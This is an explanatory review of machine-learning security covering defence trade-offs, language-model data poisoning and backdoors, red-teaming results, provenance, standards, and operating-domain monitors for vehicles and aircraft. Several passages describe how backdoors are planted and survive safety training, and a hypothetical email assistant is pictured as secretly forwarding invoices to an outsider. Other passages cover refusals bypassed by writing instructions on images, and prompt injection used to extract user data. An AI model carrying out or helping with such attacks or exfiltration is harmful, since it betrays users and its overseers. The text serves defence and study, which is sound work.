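Adversarial training can also make networks more vulnerable to backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as they became more robust to adversarial examples. The meta-review that NeurIPS published with the paper suggests that this happens because robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones, which makes them more likely to learn a trigger that the attacker has attached consistently to one class. Adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns, since an attacker can easily change them. It doesn't discourage the use of a trigger such as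 a yellow square in the corner of an image, which is large, clear and always present with the attacker's chosen label.

The evidence for this conflict is mixed. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only "partly support" the finding, and another considered the analysis of its causes too preliminary. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* reports that adversarial training can help against some triggers, depending on the kind and size of change used in training. A developer therefore cannot assume that adversarial training will help or that it will harm.

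### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu and colleagues looked for a general explanation of such interactions. They surveyed seven defences and eight risks, and proposed that overfitting and memorisation underlie most of the effects. Overfitting means that a model does better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, and for record i it is the difference between two probabilities:

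mem(i) = P[correct on i, if i was in the training data] − P[correct on i, if i was left out]

If this value is close to 1, the model classifies the record correctly only because it trained on that record. Unusual records tend to have high values, since there are no similar records from which the model could learn the same answer.

The framework connects defences and attacks through factors that affect overfitting or memorisation. These include the amount of training data, the number of rare cases, the size of the model, the difference between its outputs on training records and new ones, and the distance from the training records to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. For each factor that a defence and an attack share, a researcher checks whether the defence changes it in a way that helps the attacker. For example, differential privacy makes outputs on training records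 and new ones more alike, which hinders membership inference. But it also tends to leave records closer to the decision boundary, which makes evasion easier because a smaller alteration can change the answer.

The table summarises what Duddu and colleagues found for five of the defences. Group fairness means training a model to treat groups such as men and women alike. Explanations show a user which parts of an input, or which training records, most influenced an answer.

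| Defence | Reduces | Can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Poisoning, copying of the model, membership inference, recovery of training records, leaks of general facts about the training data, unequal accuracy across groups |
| Removing outliers | Evasion, poisoning | Membership inference, leaks of sensitive attributes, unequal treatment |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, recovery of records, leaks of sensitive attributes | Evasion, poisoning, unequal accuracy across groups |
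| Group fairness | Unequal treatment, leaks of sensitive attributes and of general facts | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference |
| Explanations | Undetected bias | Evasion, poisoning, copying, membership inference, recovery of records, leaks of sensitive attributes |

Several of these entries have exceptions. Some studies found that differential privacy reduces poisoning, and others found that it can make a model more robust to evasion with the right training settings. Outliers in the training data are the easiest targets for membership inference, but removing them and retraining makes the new model memorise other records more strongly, and these become the easy targets.

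Nobody had studied 14 of the 56 combinations of defence and risk, and Duddu and colleagues tested predictions for two of them. One prediction was that training a model for group fairness would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output, but only if the data contained few attributes. They tested this on a model that uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. As predicted, fairness training raised the attacker's average error from 0.85 to 0.95 when the data had ten attributes, but made almost no difference with 20 or 30. In the ten-attribute case, it also lowered the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%.

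Duddu and colleagues also predicted that explanations would reveal general facts about the training data. To test this, they had an attacker use only the explanations to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With one explanation method and the 15 most relevant attributes, the attacker was right 81% of the time. Duddu and colleagues expected the attack to weaken with more attributes, and its accuracy fell to 50% with 35 of them. In a separate test of model size, however, the attacker was right 70% of the time against the same model with all 42 attributes. The explanations clearly leaked information, but the effect of the number of attributes is less certain than the framework suggests.

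The framework helps researchers decide what to test, but it does not reliably predict results. It describes correlations, and when factors point in different directions, the researcher has to decide which matters most. A researcher who already knows the result can therefore find an explanation that fits it.

Waheed and colleagues built a software library, Amulet, to measure such interactions. One test addressed a gap in the earlier survey by measuring how adversarial training affects the leaking of sensitive attributes. The shared factors suggested that it would reduce leakage, although Duddu and colleagues had warned that another factor might decide the outcome. On census data, an attacker's accuracy at guessing a person's race from the model's output rose from 58.6% to 60.6%. Results on face images were inconsistent, and Waheed and colleagues found no clear evidence of an effect.

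Adversarial training may also make a model easier to copy. In a test on face images, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agreed rose from 88% to almost 100% as the training allowed larger changes to the images. But the original's accuracy fell from 81% to 66%, so it may have become easier to copy because it had become cruder. In that case, the attacker gained a closer copy of a less accurate model. Removing outliers had little effect on copying.

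### A privacy defence that stops some backdoors

Side effects can also be helpful. Waheed and colleagues tested differential privacy against a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion weights. They trained the model on 67,349 examples to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In some examples, they inserted the meaningless word "cf" and changed the label to the attacker's choice. They then measured how often the model gave the attacker's answer to new reviews containing "cf".

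| Poisoned examples | No defence | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | Differential privacy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Under private training, a few dozen poisoned examples are too weak to teach the model the trigger, but thousands that all push the model in the same direction can. Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

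The formal guarantee does not explain all of this protection. Its limit of e^ε applies to a change in one record and grows to e^(kε) for k records. For 67 records and ε = 1, the limit is about 10²⁹, which is too large to be useful. The model still resisted the backdoor, presumably because capping each example's influence and adding noise weakened this particular attack. An attacker who designed the poisoned examples with private training in mind might need fewer of them. Waheed and colleagues also point to earlier studies of smaller models in which private training sometimes made poisoning more effective.

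ONION, a defence aimed at the backdoor itself, did better when there were many poisoned examples. It uses a language model to identify words that are unlikely in their context, then deletes them from both the training examples and new inputs. It removed the trigger "cf" from every input that contained it and kept the attack success rate near 8% however many examples the attacker had poisoned, while lowering accuracy by about two points. But "cf" stands out in an English sentence, and a trigger made of ordinary words would probably be much harder for ONION to find.

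### Flaws that later training or compression does not remove

Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in language models survived safety training, so a developer who adapts someone else's model can't rely on such training to remove them. The way training works helps to explain why. Suppose the email assistant behaves normally unless a message contains a certain odd phrase, in which case it forwards the user's invoices to an outside address. Safety training shows the model many requests with the desired responses. If none of them contains the phrase, the model already responds more or less as it should, so the loss is low and training does little to correct the weights responsible for the hidden behaviour. It may still disturb those weights by accident.

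Ordinary tests can also miss a backdoor. In Waheed and colleagues' experiment, models with a fully working backdoor had accuracy on normal reviews within one percentage point of the clean model's. The developer could guess at triggers and train the model to behave well when they appear, which works if one of the guesses is close enough to the real trigger. If none is, the model might learn to distinguish the real trigger more precisely from similar phrases, which would make the backdoor even harder to find.

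Compressing a model can cause a flaw that was not active in the version the developer tested. Developers often store a language model's weights less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Suppose a small filter gives each of three suspicious words a weight of 1.4 and blocks any message that scores 4 or more. A message with all three words scores 4.2, so the filter blocks it. If the developer rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, the same message scores 3 and gets through.

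This could happen by accident, but an attacker who publishes a model could also arrange it. The attacker would look for weights that behave well as published but badly once a buyer compresses the model by rounding them. Many different sets of weights round to the same compressed model, so the attacker has considerable freedom to adjust the published version until it passes the buyer's tests. Duddu and colleagues suggest lower precision as one way to reduce a model's capacity to memorise, so a developer might compress a model to protect privacy. The developer should therefore run the security tests on the compressed version that people will use.

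### Fixes that interfere with each other

Some defences depend on a weakness that another defence removes. A model's owner can add a watermark by training the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then use those answers to prove later that someone has stolen it. The watermark is effectively a backdoor that the owner controls. Removing outliers could delete the examples that teach the watermark, and differential privacy limits their influence. Duddu and colleagues report that watermarking conflicts with both differential privacy and adversarial training.

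Owners can also identify stolen copies with fingerprints, which require no change to training. Some methods find adversarial examples that fool the original model, then check whether they fool the suspected copy in the same way. Such examples become harder to find as the original becomes more robust. Waheed and colleagues note that adversarial training has defeated some fingerprinting methods based on the decision boundary.

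Protecting privacy can conflict with other aims because it limits what a model reveals about individual records. Duddu and colleagues cite results showing that a model cannot fully achieve both differential privacy and group fairness. The noise that protects the training data reduces accuracy most for small groups, and it also makes explanations less accurate.

Running two models side by side may not avoid these conflicts. Suppose one road-sign classifier withstands faint changes to the image and another withstands stickers. If the vehicle follows the more confident of the two, an attacker can use a sticker to make the first classifier confidently wrong. If the vehicle requires them to agree, the attacker can still make them disagree, and the vehicle must then act without a reading of the sign. An attacker who can influence the training data can also plant a backdoor. Researchers have combined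 a backdoor with small changes to the input, and defences against either attack alone did not stop the combination.

Defences can also support each other. Lecuyer and colleagues arrived at randomised smoothing by adding noise to an image's pixels in the manner of differential privacy, which gives a certificate against small alterations. But researchers have measured far fewer combinations of defences than single defences, and Amulet cannot yet apply two training-time defences to the same model. The seven defences in Duddu and colleagues' survey form 21 pairs, and testing each pair against all eight risks would take 168 experiments for one model and one dataset. Amulet's results also varied with the dataset, the strength of the defence and the number of poisoned examples.

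## What can careful engineering achieve without a better model?

Retraining a model to remove one weakness can open another, but developers and operators can also protect the system around the model. They can check where the model's data and weights came from, test each version before release, restrict how outsiders query it, and plan for successful attacks. These measures don't change how a model classifies a road sign with stickers on it, but they can make attacks harder to prepare and easier to notice, and they can help the operator recover. How much they help depends largely on what attackers do in practice.

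### What real attackers do

Researchers usually use gradients to build evasion attacks, but criminals seem to rely on simpler methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) drew their 100 adversarial phishing pages from those that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. The other pages they inspected were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. In 25 of the 100 adversarial pages, the attackers had changed the style of the company's name. They had blurred the logo in 23, cropped it or other parts of the page in 20, and masked something in only 3.

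Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone used gradients to make these pages, but they cannot rule it out. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Pages it classified as harmless with high confidence would not have reached the analysts, so the most successful attacks may be missing.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers had simply removed the logo, which leaves a logo-based detector unable to tell which company the page imitates. Several detectors also had a weakness unrelated to attackers, because they compare pages with a stored list of logos and layouts that goes out of date when companies redesign their websites. Keeping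 the list current is routine maintenance that doesn't require a better model.

Fraudsters have used equally basic methods against face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People trying to claim unemployment benefits wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of somebody else.

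Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report similar experience at Microsoft. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. By October 2024 Microsoft's team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations, and basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones or better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused illegal requests in text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. The results show that these methods can work, but because the testers were professionals, they don't show which methods criminals choose.

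The evidence is thinner in other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence that a real network intrusion has used gradients, though such an attack would be hard to recognise afterwards. Whether attackers use gradients may also matter less than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can try random changes instead and keep whichever works best.

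Attackers presumably use simple methods because these take little effort and still work, so blocking those methods should stop attackers who lack the resources for more elaborate ones. However, automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red could make the more elaborate methods easy to use as well.

### Where the data and weights came from

Protection against poisoning starts with knowing whether a file is the one its publisher released. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash. A buyer who compares the hash of a downloaded model with the published one can detect any change made after its release. But an attacker who controls the publisher's website could replace both the model and the hash. A digital signature solves this as long as the publisher's secret key is safe, because nobody can produce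 a valid signature without the key.

Neither method shows that the model was safe to begin with. If someone planted a backdoor before the publisher signed the file, the signature will still be valid. Developers therefore also need to control who can alter data, weights and settings during development. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires separate development environments with least privilege, meaning that each person and program has only the access it needs. Someone who can edit the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a language model, can change what the email assistant does without having to fool the model. ETSI also recommends logging changes to this prompt.

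Large language models are harder to protect because so much of their training data comes from the public web. Earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

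The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. They ran every combination three times, which required 72 models.

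One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not weaken the attack. The table shows how small a share of the training data was poisoned.

| Model | Training text | Poisoned documents | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
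| 600 million weights | about 12 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | about 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of the larger dataset would have to place about 155,000 of them, whereas one person could easily publish 250 web pages. The attacker would still have to get a developer to collect those pages, but a larger dataset also provides more places to put them.

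Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, so they should know who wrote it as well as which company supplied it.

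These results suggest that spot checks are unlikely to find poisoned documents. The larger dataset contains roughly 155 million documents if the clean ones are about as long as the poisoned ones. A person who reads 10,000 of them at random has only about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. An automatic filter might catch this attack because random tokens are conspicuous, but other poisoned documents could look like ordinary text.

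Records of where training data came from are useful even when nobody notices the poison before training. ETSI recommends recording at least the source of scraped data, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher later discovers that a website served poisoned pages in March, a developer with these records can check whether the training data include pages collected from that site that month, and which models were trained on them. The records do not help with poison that nobody reports, and the developer may still have to retrain an affected model.

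The danger to finished products is somewhat uncertain because Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They also studied only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Still, the study gives developers good reason to stop treating a tiny share of untrusted data as harmless.

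### Testing each release

Before releasing a new version, a developer can rerun every attack that worked on an earlier one. Rerunning them does not show how the system will respond to a new attack, but many attackers reuse old ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the character strings that gradient methods produce.

One run per attack is not enough because a language model's responses vary. If an old attack still works 5% of the time, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time. The developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

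Changing the model can also make old results irrelevant. Larger models are often better at reading base64, a way of encoding text using letters, digits and a few symbols. A small model may be safe from instructions in base64 only because it cannot decode them, and a company that replaces it with a larger one loses this protection. ETSI recommends a new security evaluation after any major update, and requires companies that use a released model to rerun its evaluations themselves.

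The tests should cover the whole product. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions a system had. They then hid instructions in outside content to make the system write a script that called those functions, ran the script, and extracted private user data. Testing only the model's refusals would probably have missed this attack.

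Realistic data matter too. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the phishing detector PhishZoo caught 78% of the phishing pages but had a false-alarm rate of 93%. Someone who looked only at the detection rate could have released an unusable detector.

Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a product without saying how long the testers worked, what access they had or which problems remain. The announcement is much more informative if the company publishes those details.

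### Limiting queries and the detail of outputs

Many attackers develop an attack by testing variations of it on the target system. A 2021 phishing competition, which Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, suggests how much a limit on queries would hinder them. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. They could submit as many versions as they liked, and each detector returned its estimated probability that the page was phishing.

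Four teams beat all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only the last team, which had probably automated its search. The winning team saved queries by taking more time. Its two members, both specialists, finished after 42 days, while one person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. A limit can thus turn a low-effort automated attack into slow expert work, which will deter some attackers but not all.

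Returning less detailed outputs makes each query less useful to an attacker. If an attacker's change lowers the phishing probability from 95% to 70%, a precise score shows that the change helped. A detector that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" gives the same answer before and after. Withholding scores also makes it harder to copy a model or to tell whether a record was in its training data, though some attacks need only the final answer. The email assistant benefits less, because its output is text the user has to read.

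Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's system against spam, which checks whether a program is operating the account, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether its activity resembles a spammer's before it examines the content of a post. Blocked attackers usually cannot tell which check they failed, and the system may respond differently to the same post, so practicing on the real system is slow and confusing.

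This kind of secrecy works only while the attacker has no good substitute for the target. Anyone who buys a vehicle that uses the road-sign classifier can test stickered signs on it in private for as long as they like.

### Logs, incidents and rollback

Logs can help an operator notice attacks and improve the system. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one security company does this. Its detector blocks pages it classifies as phishing with high confidence, lets through those it classifies as harmless, and queues the uncertain cases for analysts. The analysts' decisions then become examples for improving the detector.

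The analysts have limited time, so the company has to decide which mistakes to fix first. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded the detector, without mentioning phishing. Most people easily recognised some of the fakes, but other fakes deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. The company could reasonably start with the pages that fool users as well as the detector.

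For the email assistant, a useful log would record which messages the model read, which version of the model and prompt it used, and what it sent. After a leak, investigators could find the hostile email and search for other users who received it. But the log may contain private correspondence, so the operator has to protect it and decide how long to keep it.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the system, which requires the old weights and the prompt, filters and other settings used with them. Suppose version 7 of the assistant contains a backdoor that entered with new training data. Returning to version 6 removes the backdoor if version 6 did not use the same data, but it also brings back any weaknesses the developer fixed in version 7. The operator may do better to switch off the assistant's ability to send mail until a clean version is ready, and should test this procedure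 before it is needed.

Old versions of a model remain a risk after the operator stops using them. An attacker who finds a discarded copy could use it to develop attacks that might work on its successor. ETSI requires operators to securely delete the data and configuration of retired models.

### What the standards require

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted its standard in December 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, the NCSC and CISA. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference affects several of the measures above.

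| Activity | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing data and weights | Document where public training data came from; publish hashes of released model components | Record the source and time of collection for scraped data |
| Testing | Test every model and system before release | Use independent security testers |
| Limiting queries | Apply controls against attacks through a public interface, such as rate limits | |
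| Monitoring | Log the actions of the system and its users | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |

An organisation could therefore meet the requirements by collecting logs that nobody analyses. The standard also requires developers and operators to design systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it gives no success rate or threat model for judging whether they have done so. Since no known method makes a model withstand all such attacks, compliance depends largely on how an assessor interprets the phrase. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

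NIST already publishes a large catalogue of security controls for ordinary computer systems, SP 800-53, and is writing "overlays" that adapt these controls to particular uses of AI. An organisation that already follows the catalogue could add the AI measures to its existing work. But progress has been slow. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which NIST issued in January for discussion before writing a first public draft, is an annotated outline for the use and fine-tuning of predictive models. The project's website, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists only one publication, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The overlays will also be optional, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as they find relevant.

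The NCSC and ETSI agree on much because both treat AI security as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity. Writing for the NCSC in December 2025, David C advised restricting models that read an outsider's text. ETSI has a similar but more general rule that a system should receive only the permissions its functions require.

Evidence on how far organisations follow any of this is poor. Published figures on compliance with the ETSI standard are hard to find, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Apruzzese and colleagues collected surveys in which practitioners mostly gave attacks on models low priority, but these date from 2020 to 2022. Some firms, including Facebook and the phishing-detection companies, had layered defences and human review before these standards existed, but firms that share such details with researchers are probably not typical.

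### When every check succeeds and the model still fails

Suppose the developer of the road-sign classifier follows all of this advice, so they know the source of every training image, sign the weights, and test each version against every sticker attack on record. An attacker then puts a new pattern of tape on a stop sign. The signature is still valid because nobody has changed the file. Query limits don't help because the attacker practised on a classifier from a scrapped car. The log may help investigators after a crash, but returning to the previous version may not prevent another crash, since the same tape might fool that version too.

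The email assistant has the same problem. Its operator can identify the hostile email within minutes and still be too late to recall the documents the assistant sent. A "known good state" for a model also means only a version in which nobody has yet found a serious fault.

Some engineering decisions can protect a system even when the model does not recognise an attack. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system does not need, such as a model's ability to handle several kinds of input when the product uses only one. Microsoft's testers got past a model's refusals by writing instructions on an image. If the product had needed only text, its developer could have prevented this attack by blocking images.

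## What does limiting the operating conditions of vehicles and aircraft achieve?

Engineers can also limit the conditions in which vehicles and aircraft rely on a model. The operator of the vehicle with the road-sign classifier cannot stop the classifier from misreading some signs, but can decide on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds the vehicle may rely on it. These limits are easiest to enforce when the vehicle can reliably measure whether it is within them, and harder when it has to recognise a condition with the same cameras and models that may fail. They offer little protection against an attack under the permitted conditions.

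### From a description to a safe stop

An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions for which engineers design an automated system. The term comes from the car industry, where the engineering society SAE International defines it in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. Ryan and McDermid quote the definition in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* Under it, the conditions can include environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The international standard ISO 34503 gives developers a common vocabulary for describing these conditions, which it sorts into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

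For the road-sign vehicle, the description might be "mapped roads with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h, in daylight, with no more than light rain and no roadworks". The developer then collects training images that cover these conditions. Five types of road, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 60 combinations, which would require 60,000 images at 1,000 per combination. Excluding snow and darkness leaves 30 combinations and halves the number of images. The developer tests the classifier in each combination separately, because it can perform well on average and still fail often in, say, low sun on wet roads.

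During operation, the vehicle has to check that it is still inside the domain. Position and speed are easy to measure, while rain and roadworks are harder. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun proposes using what testing reveals about the probability of failure to make warnings from this check more accurate. When the vehicle leaves the domain, it falls back to a safe state, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. On a quiet street it might pull over and stop. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs a pilot or simpler software that can take over.

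Aviation engineers have long described operating conditions in a similar way. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of altitude and speed combinations at which it should function. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues adapted this practice to machine learning in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. In their example, a learned component works only during take-off, at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet and at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound). The designers have too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above, and other software has to handle take-offs below that.

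To describe an operating domain fully, designers have to state how the conditions depend on each other as well as the range of each one. An aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would be within the separate ranges for speed and altitude, but no airport has a runway that high. Stating these dependencies becomes difficult when there are dozens of conditions.

### Detecting people under an air taxi

Flight tests at the German Aerospace Center show how much a limited domain can help. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested a neural network that uses a downward-facing camera to look for people on a landing pad, because an air taxi must not land if anyone is there. The researchers used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and mannequins in place of people. They set tighter operating limits for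 the network than for the aircraft.

| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network | Why it matters to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People take up fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | A tilted view changes the shape of a person |
| Place | The airfield | Four overlapping areas of the airfield | The background stays much the same |

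One monitor compared these values with their limits. Satellite navigation measures altitude from a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the software looked up the terrain's height on a map and subtracted it to get the height above ground.

A separate monitor computed each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the grey levels are and falls when contrast is low. Torens and colleagues also describe how to combine the four values into a single distance from the training images and reject any image whose distance exceeds a cut-off. A stricter cut-off should make the remaining detections more reliable, but it leaves the aircraft without any detections more often.

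The system marked the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor found a problem. In the proposed design, a warning light comes on when the system rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can still look at the camera image and take over.

The drone made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects for the network to find. They measured precision, the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall, the share of the objects it found. Over the whole sample, precision was 0.74 and recall was 0.51. For images taken inside the network's domain, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

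Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because six of the 12 flights deliberately broke at least one limit. A typical operator would leave the domain less often and so gain less by filtering. But without retraining, the same network missed about half the mannequins overall and only about one in eight inside the domain.

Missing one person in eight is still a lot for a system meant to keep an aircraft from landing on people. The aircraft can hover and take several images, and if each had an independent 13% chance of missing a person, three in a row would all miss that person only 0.2% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a person who is hard to detect in one image is likely to be hard to detect in the next. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the tests did not show whether an aircraft would abort a landing safely.

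### Conditions that people describe and conditions that matter to a network

Ryan and McDermid object that people describe a domain in human terms, such as fog and road layout, while a network computes its answer from arrays of numbers. Fog may impair a human driver more than it impairs the network, and the network may fail on something that no driver would notice. In one of their examples, an object detector classified street art on a building as a bus, and an ordinary list of weather and road types would not mention street art. They argue that detailed descriptions of the domain can create false confidence, even when developers collect more data and test more unusual cases.

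They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. A pedestrian crossing a road is an ordinary event to a person, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost track of her path. The safety driver was distracted.

Ryan and McDermid's short position paper includes no experiment to show how often such mismatches occur. The air-taxi tests support its position only in part. People chose the conditions of height, speed and camera angle using the training data and their own judgement, and restricting them clearly made the network more reliable. On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of adhesive tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy, which they had chosen after interviewing experts, hardly differed from those of normal images. Only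 the edge measure revealed the blur, staying at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it. If the experts had left out that measure, the monitor would have accepted the blurred images.

Kaakai and colleagues describe the same danger in the take-off example. Suppose the designers list altitude and speed but leave out air temperature. In unusually warm air, at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, the model gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225. Both listed values are within their limits, so a monitor does not flag the input. They call such inputs "novelty" data and warn that monitoring may not detect them. The designers would have listed temperature if they had known it mattered.

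Checking the output can catch some of these cases, for example by rejecting a control setting outside a plausible range. Kaakai and colleagues describe another fault, in which a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet and so moves a forbidden input into the permitted range. A second, independent measurement helps with this fault.

Developers could also derive the domain from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that experts often describe complex systems incompletely, partly because they cannot foresee how all the conditions affect each other. In their method, each recorded operating condition i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls as x gets further away. The scores combine as

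α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) ... (1 − α_N(x))

and x is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. If two recorded flights give a new one scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give 0, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This can capture a domain with an irregular shape, but somebody still has to choose what to record. If nobody recorded the air temperature, the method cannot take it into account.

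Ryan and McDermid would instead investigate the trained network to find where it fails, then build monitors and other protections against those failures. They admit they do not know how feasible this is. Retraining could also change where the network fails, so the engineers might have to repeat the investigation each time.

### How a monitor changes the accident rate

A simple calculation shows what a monitor can do when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose a vehicle spends 99% of its time inside its domain and 1% outside, where accidents are 50 times as frequent. Taking the rate inside the domain as 1, the overall rate is

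0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49

The 1% of driving outside the domain causes about a third of all accidents. Now suppose a monitor detects 90% of the exits and the vehicle then falls back to a state in which it has no accidents. Only 0.1% of the time is now both outside the domain and unprotected, so the rate becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.001 × 50 = 1.04

This removes over 90% of the extra risk without any change to the model. The result depends heavily on the fallback being harmless and false alarms being rare. A car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard to others, and Waymo taxis that shut down during a power cut have caused trouble in San Francisco. If the fallback has ten times the accident rate of normal driving inside the domain, the overall rate is 1.13 times that normal rate. If the monitor also raises a false alarm during 5% of the driving inside the domain, the overall rate rises to about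 1.58 times the normal rate, which is worse than having no monitor.

These averages don't hold against an attacker. The 90% detection rate is an average over exits as they normally occur, but an attacker can look for the kinds that the monitor misses. If all the exits were of those kinds, the rate in the example would go back to 1.49. No detector can learn to recognise every unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone, so an attacker with enough time can expect to find some gaps.

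An attacker can also stay within the domain. If someone puts tape on a stop sign on a mapped road, and the vehicle approaches it at 40 km/h in daylight and dry weather, every listed condition is within its limits. Simple checks on the image would hardly register the change. In an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels, like those in the air-taxi tests, a sign of 60 by 60 pixels fills about 0.3% of the picture. Tape over a tenth of the sign would change the average brightness by at most 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it turned black into white.

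A limited domain can still make some attacks harder. If a vehicle drives only inside a fenced depot, an attacker has to get past the fence to reach the signs. A low speed limit also makes a crash less severe. A taxi on public streets benefits much less, because anyone can reach the signs.

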